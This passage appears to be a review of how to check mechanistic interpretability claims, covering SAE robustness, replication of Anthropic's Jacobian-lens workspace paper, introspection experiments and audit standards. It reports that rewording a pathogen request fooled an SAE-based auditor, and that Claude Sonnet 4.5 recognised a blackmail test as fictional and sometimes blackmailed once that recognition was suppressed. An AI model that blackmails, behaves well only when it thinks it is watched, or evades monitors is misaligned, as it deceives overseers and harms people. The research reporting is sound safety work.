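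In 2025, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues published a third explanation, having found further structure in the networks, and took a step towards unifying the first two. They also tested their explanation more strictly than the earlier papers had, by turning it into a mathematical proof that a given network achieves at least a certain accuracy. An explanation that leaves out something important gives a weak guarantee or none. For 45% of the networks they trained on five items, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and checking the proof was three times faster than trying every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. But the new guarantee fell short of 95% for more than half of the networks, so the explanation is probably still incomplete.

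There are only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements of five cards, yet it still took a third team to resolve the disagreement. Researchers can't test every input to a language model, so rival accounts of one of its circuits may go unnoticed for longer.

### Guarantees against rewording

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) also aim for mathematical guarantees, but for SAEs and transcoders rather than whole explanations. They measure how well these substitutes hold up when someone rewords the input, and calculate limits on how far they can depart from the model. Despite its title, the paper doesn't prove that interpretability is impossible.

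Ladner and Althoff's paper opens with a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the most active SAE features relate to workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording. The table shows the Jaccard index of the two sets, averaged over layers.

| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased by a language model |
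|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.13 means fewer than 5 do. Other rewordings could reduce the overlap further, so these figures are upper limits on the worst-case overlap.

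The formal part of the paper covers all rewordings of a certain kind at once. At a given layer, Ladner and Althoff construct a continuous region $\mathcal{H}$ that contains the activations from the reworded sentences. They then look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\max_i \left|h_i-\hat h_i\right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $h$. Searching for bad cases gives a lower limit on $\delta$, and a verification program proves an upper one. For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the proven limit was below 1, which is about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model's own activations. Both limits rose in later layers, so the growing error isn't merely an artefact of a cautious proof.

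Retraining the SAE with this limit in mind lowered the limit by about 90% at layer 6. The interpretation didn't become much more stable, since the program could guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features after rewording. Much of this instability may come from the model. GPT-2 changed its top prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements, and if the model processes the new sentence differently, an accurate SAE should show different features. Some of the synonyms may also have changed the meaning, because WordNet, the dictionary that supplied them, lists synonyms for every sense of a word.

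Most of the guarantees are for GPT-2, and each covers only one layer because the verification programs can't yet handle a whole model. The region $\mathcal{H}$ comes from sampled activations at that layer, with no proof that the activations from every reworded sentence fall inside it. An SAE could also pass while having no feature for the concept an auditor cares about.

### Controls to look for in a paper

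Which controls matter most depends on the claim. The table lists them by the alternative that each could rule out.

| Alternative explanation | Control to look for | Details to check |
|---|---|---|
| Any network would give this result | The same analysis on randomised networks or a randomised SAE | What was random, how many copies, and whether the paper compares individual scores as well as averages |
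| The finding is the luckiest of many | A correction for multiple tests, or a held-out test | How many features, layers and prompts the authors searched |
| The circuit depends on these prompts | Repeated searches on resampled prompts | The average overlap between circuits, as well as the average accuracy |
| The circuit depends on the settings | Results for other kinds of ablation and other search methods | Whether the authors chose the reported setting before seeing the results |
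| Another mechanism fits equally well | An intervention for which the two explanations predict different outputs | Whether the authors looked for backup components |
| The patch opened an unused path | A repeat with only the part of the direction that can affect the output | How much of the effect remains |
| The features depend on the wording | The same features on paraphrased prompts | Whether the model's output changed too |

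Several of these controls take little extra compute, so compute is rarely a good reason to omit them, even for large models. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a null baseline that randomly rotates the activations at one layer, or reinitialises a single block, needs at most one extra run of the model per input, and resampling can reuse stored activations.

Readers checking a claim that a feature responds to a concept can start with the number of features searched, because no other number in the paper can be interpreted without it. For a claim about a circuit, they can start with the result under a second kind of ablation.

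## Claims about closed models: outside review and replication on open ones

Many of the best-known interpretability findings concern Claude, whose weights only Anthropic has. For example, researchers using natural language autoencoders reported that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Outsiders can't add a null baseline to such a study or try a second kind of ablation, but they can examine what the developer published, ask for further tests, or repeat the method on an open model.

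The published material alone is often not enough to check a claim. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Under its six-field rubric, only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable from the information released with them. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the protocol, and lack of access to the evaluation conditions. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. The documents concern performance, safety and reliability, and the study's abstract gives no separate count for interpretability claims, so the 21% does not apply to them. The rate for interpretability claims could well be lower, because outsiders can often test a model's performance by sending it prompts, but they can't see its activations that way.

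### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, shows how much outsiders can do when a developer helps them. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a small part of a language model's activity plays a role like that of the "global workspace" in the human brain. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace that many specialised systems can read. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

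Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, an improvement on the older logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's output weights at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing, much as feature browsers do to list promoted tokens. It often gives nonsense in early layers because the model represents a concept differently at different layers. The Jacobian lens therefore estimates what the remaining layers do to the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. The method has four steps.

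1. For the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, compute how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at that token and every later one. This table of effects is a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over token positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

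3. Multiply the activations of interest by this average table, then apply the model's usual rescaling and its output weights $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

4. List the tokens with the highest values. These are the words that the activations would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

The averaging matters most. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. On one prompt, increasing the first raises the score of "spider" at a rate of 2, and increasing the second raises it at a rate of 3. On another prompt, the rates are 2 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens reads "spider" from the first number alone. The researchers want this because they are looking for representations that mean the same thing in many contexts. But the lens misses the second number, which had the larger effect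 on both prompts.

The lens gives one direction $\mathbf{j}_v$ for every token $v$ in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as all the activations that a few of these directions can add up to:

$$\sum_{v\in S} c_v\,\mathbf{j}_v,\qquad c_v\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k.$$

The paper describes the choice of $k$ as somewhat arbitrary. It also acknowledges the limitation that concepts needing more than one token have no direction of their own.

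### What Anthropic claims and what it released

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes the main experiments. In one, Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to the correct ones for China.

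An experiment with a Spanish passage is more informative because it also tests a prediction about where the intervention should have no effect. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A more drastic intervention, removing the most active J-space contents everywhere, reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero but left fluency and sentiment classification roughly unchanged. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

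The claims that bear most directly on safety are about particular models. In a test that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The model never threatened blackmail in its normal state, but sometimes did after the researchers turned off the directions for these and similar words. The researchers suggest that its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

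Anthropic released code for the core methods, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration where readers can apply the lens to Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Researchers have to fit a separate lens to each model, so the demonstration shows what is in Qwen's J-space. For Claude, readers have only the readouts Anthropic chose to publish.

### Reviewers who could ask for tests

Anthropic also invited commentaries from neuroscientists, researchers on AI consciousness, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing.

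They mainly objected that the draft had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none change in brain activity that occurs when a stimulus reaches awareness. A weaker stimulus causes only a local response that soon fades. They proposed showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast and checking whether its J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond smoothly. They also thought a capacity of about 25 concepts was high compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory.

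Anthropic added analyses after these queries. On ambiguous prompts, the early layers represented the ambiguity and the later J-space quickly settled on one interpretation. Many of the 25 concepts were also aspects of the same idea, leaving about six distinct ideas. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

The review therefore produced evidence that the first draft lacked. But Anthropic ran the tests and reported the results itself, so an error in its code or data could have gone unnoticed. Dehaene and Naccache also helped create the theory that inspired the paper, so their objections are more persuasive than their description of the finding as a landmark.

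### The same tests on Qwen

Using an advance draft of the paper, Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also tested the findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted a lens to it with 25 passages of 128 tokens instead of 1,000 prompts. The paper's tests had suggested that this smaller sample would be enough. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) reports mixed results.

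| Test on Qwen | Result | Nanda's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual concepts, reading and swapping | Replicated | – |
| Typos | Replicated | – |
| Associations | Low scores, but he counts it as replicated | The test accepted only one answer, and relevant words ranked much higher than others |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success | – |
| Swapping a word that the model is about to report | Weak positive effect | Qwen is a different and weaker model, so some results should differ |
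| Multi-step recall of facts | Weak effect, with a simpler explanation | The questions were too easy |
| Planning rhymes | Failed | Experimenter error or a less capable model |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed | Experimenter error or a less capable model |

The recall test shows why a replication needs the original's controls as well as its main experiment. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then look up its capital. Or the directions for "France" and "Paris" might both contain a general component for Frenchness. In that case, swapping "France" for another country could change the answer even if the model never used the country as an intermediate step.

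Researchers can test the two explanations by swapping the answer directly. If Frenchness explains the effect, swapping "Paris" should work about as well as swapping "France". In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate word worked significantly better, which supports the two-step explanation, whereas in Qwen swapping the answer always worked better. Without that comparison, the recall test would have looked like a weak success.

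For the tests that read a concept from the lens, Nanda's team measured the harmonic mean of the correct word's rank:

$$\text{score}=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1/r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the word's rank on prompt $i$, and 1 is best. This measure is generous to a lens that works only some of the time. If the correct word ranks first on half the prompts and 1,000th on the rest, the score is about 2. A reader who wants to know how often the lens works also needs the individual ranks.

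Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it. He declines to judge whether it resembles a global workspace. He says he already expected something like this, so he needed less evidence than a sceptic would. His confidence also comes largely from Anthropic's measurements. The evidence he found especially compelling includes Claude's results on poetry and arithmetic, the two tests that failed on Qwen.

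Nanda's team also found, in a result the paper had not reported, that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. The finding is preliminary, because the researchers selected the prompts by hand and removing the tokens outright had little effect. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations, but a lens limited to single tokens could not show them because those vocabularies have no single tokens for such phrases.

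### A close match on Llama and a defeat on GPT-2

Other outsiders tested parts of the paper within weeks. One independent researcher fitted a lens to a layer of Llama 3.3 70B and measured how much of the vectors for concepts such as "elephants" lay along the lens's strongest directions. The top 200 directions accounted for 6.1%, which the researcher considered a faithful replication of the 6% to 7% reported for Claude.

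The match depends on stopping at 200. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so $r$ random directions would hold an average share of about $r/8192$.

| Directions included | Share of the concept vectors | Share expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% | 2% |
| 1,076 | 50% | 13% |
| 4,450 | 90% | 54% |

The lens's directions clearly hold more than random ones would, but the share rises steadily, with no natural boundary at 6%. The researcher also used a fixed number of the strongest directions in the Jacobian, whereas Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space by sums of a few word directions.

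The same researcher then split each concept vector into a part inside the boundary and a part outside it, injected each separately, and asked Llama whether it noticed anything. With six concepts and 200 directions, the results fitted the theory, but with sixteen concepts they reversed. The researcher tried other boundaries and switched from measuring the probability of "yes" to recording what the model said. With the boundary at 2,000 directions, the model named the inside part 80% of the time and never named the outside part. This boundary could be real, but the researcher chose it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new concepts.

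A follow-up combined the inside part of one concept with the outside part of another. Llama named one of the two concepts in only 3 of 12 trials, and each time it was the one that supplied the inside part. If Llama were equally likely to name either concept, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

Another independent test compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million parameters. The logit lens was better at every layer of the smaller model and at every layer of the larger one except one, where the two nearly tied. The copied code passed two checks. It gave exactly the logit lens's output when the Jacobian was replaced with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the effects it estimated matched those measured by actually making tiny changes.

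The test itself was less suitable. It first scored each lens on how well it recovered the model's next token, but Gurnee and colleagues say the Jacobian lens mainly shows words that are neither copies of the input nor predictions of the next token. It then scored the lenses on the five tokens that followed, which is closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose, and the Jacobian lens did worse again. Neither comparison involved an intermediate step like "spider", and GPT-2 may be too weak to compute many such steps. The result is evidence against the claim that the Jacobian lens is better on every model, but only weak evidence about whether larger models have a workspace.

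### How much of the workspace comes from the measure

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, objects to the method itself in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026). He points out that the lens selects directions by their average effect on what the model will say, so it is no surprise that the J-space is reportable. He argues that most of the other properties, such as use in reasoning, naturally accompany reportability. He also says that if a theory equates consciousness with reportable information and researchers test it with reports, no result could contradict it.

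Hoel's argument is right about reportability, and Gurnee and colleagues say that they searched for that property first and tested the others afterwards. His argument is weaker against the swap experiments. Claude could have been ready to report the word "spider" without the word influencing the number of legs it gave. The swap would then have failed, as some of the tests did on Qwen. The narrower claim, that the model reasons with these representations, is therefore testable. Calling them a workspace is a separate claim, and a commenter on Hoel's essay argues that it adds nothing testable, because any network that chains steps efficiently would reuse its intermediate results.

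In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens preferentially finds directions along which small disturbances grow most, and do so coherently. When they changed a task in ways that should affect this coherence, the lens's response changed as they predicted. They take no position on whether such directions form a global workspace. Their theory suggests that, as a control, readers could apply the lens to a network that has coherent directions but no need for a workspace, and see how workspace-like the results look.

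Hoel's other main objection is to the paper's division of Claude's layers into three blocks: an early one without readable content, a middle one that acts as the workspace, and a late one that prepares the output. The authors call their choice of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc". The evidence for the blocks comes from CKA, a similarity measure that is high for two layers when words whose directions are close together at one layer are also close together at the other. Neighbouring layers should score highly in any model, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but the sharp edges between blocks need explaining.

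The paper shows those edges clearly for Sonnet 4.5, but notes that the change is more gradual in some models and that leaving layers out of the plot exaggerates the sharpness. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of several open models, which found no sharp three-part pattern, though he warns against relying on it too heavily. Nanda found four or five similar but less tidy blocks in Qwen. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which also processes images. A lens fitted on a single prompt showed a broad division between early and late layers, and that division changed little between 100 and 1,000 prompts. Some division by depth is therefore probably common and doesn't depend on how much text researchers use to fit the lens. Three sharply separated blocks may be particular to Sonnet 4.5, or to the way Anthropic plotted it.

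### Can a model notice an injected thought?

Researchers have tested an earlier claim about Claude more thoroughly on open models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". Each vector was the difference between the activations on a prompt about the concept and those on neutral prompts.

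In the strictest test, a response passed only if it was coherent and if it reported an injection and named the right concept before the model's own text could reveal that concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model. It passed none of the 400 injection trials and produced no false alarms in 80 controls. The researcher concluded that large models with the usual further training don't generally have this ability, and that it probably comes from something in Anthropic's training.

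Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a different result from the same Llama model. They used 821 concepts instead of two and tried layers from 20 to 90. Llama claimed to detect an injection in up to 31.7% of coherent responses and named the right concept in up to 12.9%, with no false alarms in 50 controls. Qwen3-235B, the other model they tested, reached 53.9% for detection and 13.9% for naming the concept.

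Much of the disagreement about Llama may come from where the researchers injected the concept. Lederman and Mahowald's best layer was 30, whereas the failed replication used layer 84 for its main test and then tried layers 70, 90 and 100. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald found the right concept in only 0.7% of responses. With a true rate of 0.7%, the chance of 400 failures in a row is

$$(1-0.007)^{400}\approx 6\%.$$

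The chance was probably higher in practice, because Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent responses, graded leniently and did not require an immediate answer. The failed replication also used a compressed version of Llama's weights to reduce the cost, which may have affected the result. It used layer 84 to match the relative depth that Lindsey used in Claude, but the best depth can differ between models.

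Lederman and Mahowald's results support only part of the original claim. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it. Correct answers also came later in Qwen's responses than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen's response began, Qwen still detected injections about as often, but at the later layers its responses mentioned the right concept much less often.

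Their explanation is that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering then pushes the concept into the reply. Lindsey had suggested that Claude might similarly have a mechanism that detects abnormal activations. He also noted that it is unsurprising for a model to talk about the concept once it has reported an injection. The open-model results fit this account, but they don't show that Claude works the same way.

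Control questions suggest that the injection biases Qwen towards answering yes, so some of its apparent detection may not be introspection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. With a strong injection at layer 30, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at the layers where the test worked best, it said yes more often about its own injections than to any of these control questions, so the bias probably explains only part of the effect.

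### What a failure on another model shows

Nanda thinks his failures to replicate the poetry and arithmetic results may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. Readers can't tell from his results which of these is the cause, or whether the original claim is false.

How much a failure should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the replication was to succeed if the claim were true. Suppose that a reader gives a 70% chance that an effect occurs in capable language models generally. A hasty replication would succeed 60% of the time if the effect is real, and 10% of the time if it isn't. After a failure, the probability is

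$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.9}\approx51\%.$$

A careful replication that would detect a real effect 95% of the time is far more informative. If it fails, the probability that the effect is real drops to about 11%.

A failed replication is more informative if researchers first rule out simpler explanations. To check their implementation, they can run the original paper's released code on the same open model and compare the results. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the original protocol intervenes at every token position, so a replication that intervenes at only one position is a different experiment. To check the model, they can use only questions it answers correctly without writing out its reasoning, since a model that can't multiply without writing out the steps has no intermediate results to find. They can also choose the best layer using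 one set of concepts and test it on another.

If the effect is still absent, the general claim is weaker, but the claim about the original model may still be true. In Claude, for example, the number of characters in a line appears in the J-space only when a task requires it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports similar tests on several open models, and only Ouro, which runs the same layers several times, showed the pattern. This is evidence against a claim about language models in general, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's measurement, because Claude may resemble Ouro in this respect.

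The title of Anthropic's paper refers to "Language Models", while its summary says that Claude developed a J-space. Results from Qwen and Llama are direct evidence about language models in general but only indirect evidence about Claude.

### What a success leaves unverified

Nanda's multilingual result on Qwen makes it more likely that the lens works on language models and that Anthropic's similar result was not a fluke. But it can't rule out mistakes in Anthropic's measurements of Claude, such as mislabelled layers or omitted failed prompts, because those wouldn't have changed the results on Qwen. It also can't show whether the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's activity, or whether the three blocks in Sonnet 4.5 are as sharp as they look.

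Replication on open models is least useful for claims about one model's behaviour. Experiments on Qwen can't show why Sonnet 4.5 refrained from blackmail. Nanda also suggests a simpler explanation for the Sonnet 4.5 result. Turning off the directions for words like "fictional" makes the model less likely to write those words, and a model that never writes that a scenario is fictional may then behave differently. He still thinks there is probably some real effect. A good control would block the words in the output without changing any activations, then count how often the model threatens blackmail. Only someone with access to Sonnet 4.5 could compare the two interventions properly.

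Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory could check claims about its closed models, but they would need more than the model's answers. They would have to be able to read and change activations in the exact version the claim is about, choose their own prompts, and repeat each intervention with unrelated directions. The outside evaluators that laboratories promised in September 2026 can check interpretability claims independently only if they get this access. The weights could stay at the company, because evaluators could submit their prompts and controls in advance and receive every result, including the failures. Fitting the lens would also take little computation. Nanda's team fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight graphics processors.

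## What authors and reviewers are expected to do

Lan and colleagues point out that interpretability has no widely enforced standard for auditing experiments. How much an outsider can check therefore depends mostly on practices that research groups have copied from one another since about 2017. Some are now common, while others are mainly recommendations that several 2026 papers try to turn into rules.

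### Where the habits came from

The online journal Distill, which began in 2017, published machine-learning articles with diagrams that readers could manipulate. Many of its interpretability articles linked to notebooks, which are web pages with code that readers could run and change. Readers could use the diagrams to look at cases the authors left out of the text, and the notebooks to see steps that a written description might skip.

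Distill also tried publishing criticism. In 2019 it ran a discussion of a paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network), with comments from outside researchers and replies from the paper's authors. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began a series of articles on circuits in the journal. Distill stopped publishing in 2021, partly because the volunteers who ran it had burned out.

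According to the encyclopaedia article *Mechanistic interpretability*, Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and set up its interpretability team, which publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team kept the interactive format and the outside comments. Its 2022 paper on induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a sequence it has already processed, included comments from outsiders who had studied the same components. For *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, Neel Nanda trained SAEs on a different one-layer model and released them with a tutorial. The 2026 workspace paper also has invited commentaries.

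A replication published alongside a paper helps rule out that the result depends on the authors' own code or model. Comments can raise objections the authors would have missed or left out. But the authors choose whom to invite, and readers don't learn what a more hostile reviewer would have asked.

### What is common and what is only recommended

Nobody seems to have counted most of these practices across the field, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement.

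| Practice | What it protects against | How established it is |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive pages and demos | Selective figures | Usual in the Transformer Circuits Thread, optional elsewhere |
| Released code | Undisclosed steps in the analysis | Common for work on open models |
| Released weights or SAEs | Results that nobody else can test | Common for open models, rare for closed ones |
| Outside comments printed with the paper | Objections the authors overlooked | Rare outside the Thread |
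| Randomly chosen features | Cherry-picking | Found in some papers, otherwise recommended |
| A limitations section | Claims that sound broader than they are | Common, and some conferences require it |
| A count of failed cases | Success rates inflated by selection | Mostly recommended |
| A list of the assumptions behind a causal claim | Evidence that fits several explanations | Only recommended |

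Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random samples or the full data, and reporting negative cases. Sharkey and colleagues similarly ask for benchmarks that measure a method's average and worst performance as well as its best. If a paper shows ten excellent features from a dictionary of 4,000, readers learn only that at least 0.25% of the features are interpretable. If the researchers had instead found 70 interpretable features in a random sample of 100, readers could estimate that between about 61% and 79% of the dictionary's features are interpretable.

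A count of failures is more useful than a general warning. "The method does not work on every prompt" is true whether it fails on 5% of prompts or 75%. Readers can use the estimate that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts to judge roughly what to expect when they try it.

Companies sometimes release weights even when they sell related services. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes the release of the SAEs that Goodfire uses in Ember, its interpretability service. Anyone with the hardware can therefore test the features that Ember's customers use. Goodfire could release the SAEs because Meta had already released the models.

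### An audit of ten papers

Economists who claim that one thing caused another usually have to explain why their data support that conclusion over the alternatives. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should do the same by stating their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a particular causal explanation.

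For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't open a path the model normally leaves unused. This assumption fails in the subspace patching illusion, but you can't detect this from the patching score, which measures only how much the output changed. Lin and Liu call reporting a score like this in place of the assumptions "validation metric substitution".

They rated ten well-known papers about circuits, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), causal abstraction (matching a proposed algorithm to parts of a network) and probing. The ten include *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

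| Dimension | Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the abstract make a causal claim and give the basis for it? | 0 make an explicit claim with a basis, 2 an explicit claim without one, 8 only imply a claim |
| B | Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| C | Does the paper include a test that could show the claim to be wrong? | 0 do, 3 have only a sensitivity analysis, 7 have neither |
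| D | Does a score take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both about ways in which interpretability methods fail.

These counts can't show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and a single person rated them. Even if the ten had been a random sample, finding no dedicated section in any of them would be compatible with up to

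$$1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 26\%$$

of all papers having one, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Some ratings are also debatable. *Towards Monosemanticity* gets a "no" on dimension C, although its steering test of the Arabic feature and its comparison with a second model could have produced evidence against its claims. Neither experiment tests every assumption behind SAEs. Lin and Liu write that the paper studied GPT-2, but it studied a one-layer model that Anthropic had trained.

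An extended audit of 30 papers used two independent raters, who again found no dedicated section in any paper. This is weak evidence, because the raters had only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method, none of which would include such a section.

The raters also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of papers on which they agreed and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. On dimension B they agreed on 57% of papers. Since chance alone would give about 42%, kappa was only 0.26. On dimension D, the number of papers that substituted a score was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They suggest that the low agreement on B supports their case, because the papers state their assumptions too vaguely for raters to recognise. An unclear rating scheme could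 have the same effect.

The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Later research has already tested one of the unstated assumptions, that an SAE recovers the model's one true set of features. Patrick Leask and colleagues inserted features from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model, and found that about a third of the large SAE's features captured information the smaller one had missed. This is a problem for any claim that relies on the assumption. If the original papers had listed it, readers would have known to look for such a test.

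Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what supports it. They want the main text to number the assumptions, give a test or possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Joshi and colleagues, whose pilot study also found wording stronger than the evidence, use refusals to illustrate more careful wording. If a classifier can predict refusals from one layer's activations, authors may write that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may write that this intervention affects refusals under the tested conditions. Neither result identifies *the* refusal mechanism or shows that the intervention will work on new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

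### Competing lists of criteria

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls for claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Reproducibility here requires the method to find the same mechanism across runs and the interpretation to hold on unfamiliar inputs, so rerunning the same code is not enough.

Its main example is a translation model that renders "the doctor" as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that one neuron causes the masculine form, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male", which would not. Both interpretations fit the training data, but they predict different activations for a sentence about a male nurse. Anyone who claims that the model is biased should therefore state in advance how the neuron should respond to such sentences.

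The three criteria are sensible, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. The website Mechanistic Validity is more detailed. It is for claims that a component carries out a certain computation, and it divides the evidence into five types:

- **Construct validity:** whether the claim is well defined and could turn out to be false.
- **Internal validity:** whether interventions show that the component is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
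- **External validity:** whether the effect grows with the strength of the intervention, leaves other behaviour alone, and holds for other prompts and models.
- **Measurement validity:** whether the method gives the same result twice and does better than a null baseline.
- **Interpretive validity:** whether the wording matches the evidence.

A claim is only as strong as its weakest type of evidence, so a high score on one test can't make up for a missing one. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* applies the criteria to 13 published claims. Only two get the top verdict, "validated", and both concern toy models. Induction heads rank next, seven claims are "causally suggestive", and three, including SAE features as a class, are at or near the lowest level, "proposed". One of the seven is the circuit for the task with two names in GPT-2 Small. Its headline score of 87% comes from one kind of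 ablation, and the score falls below 50% with others.

The verdicts are the site's own judgements, with no second set of ratings for comparison. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on SAE features rates the evidence as weak for all five types. It says that nobody has tested whether features carry over between models, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites two 2024 papers with some evidence that SAEs trained on different models share concepts. The case study also describes a typical feature, so its verdict is too harsh for a well-tested one such as the Arabic feature. The framework is probably more useful as a list of missing experiments than as a ranking.

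*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a numerical test for claims that a company might file with a regulator. The company lists every combination of analytical choices that a competent researcher could defend, with a citation for each choice. It runs all $N$ combinations and uses published code to turn each resulting circuit into a claim. If $n_c$ combinations lead to claim $c$, the agreement is

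$$\pi^*=\max_c \frac{n_c}{N},$$

and the claim passes at a tolerance of $\alpha$ if $\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$. Suppose that four kinds of ablation, five sets of prompts and ten random seeds give 200 combinations, of which 130 support the same claim. The agreement is 65%, so the claim fails at a tolerance of 10%.

This spares the regulator from deciding which analysis is correct. But the company chooses the list, and it could raise the agreement by leaving out choices likely to give a different answer. The proposal's evidence comes from only one model and one task. A second test, with 924 combinations on Pythia-160M, was publicly preregistered but had not yet been run.

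A claim that passes its checks may still be true of only one model. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no agreed principle for when a finding carries over to another model, or even for what makes two circuits "the same". Circuits could count as the same if they have the same function, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or have similar weights.

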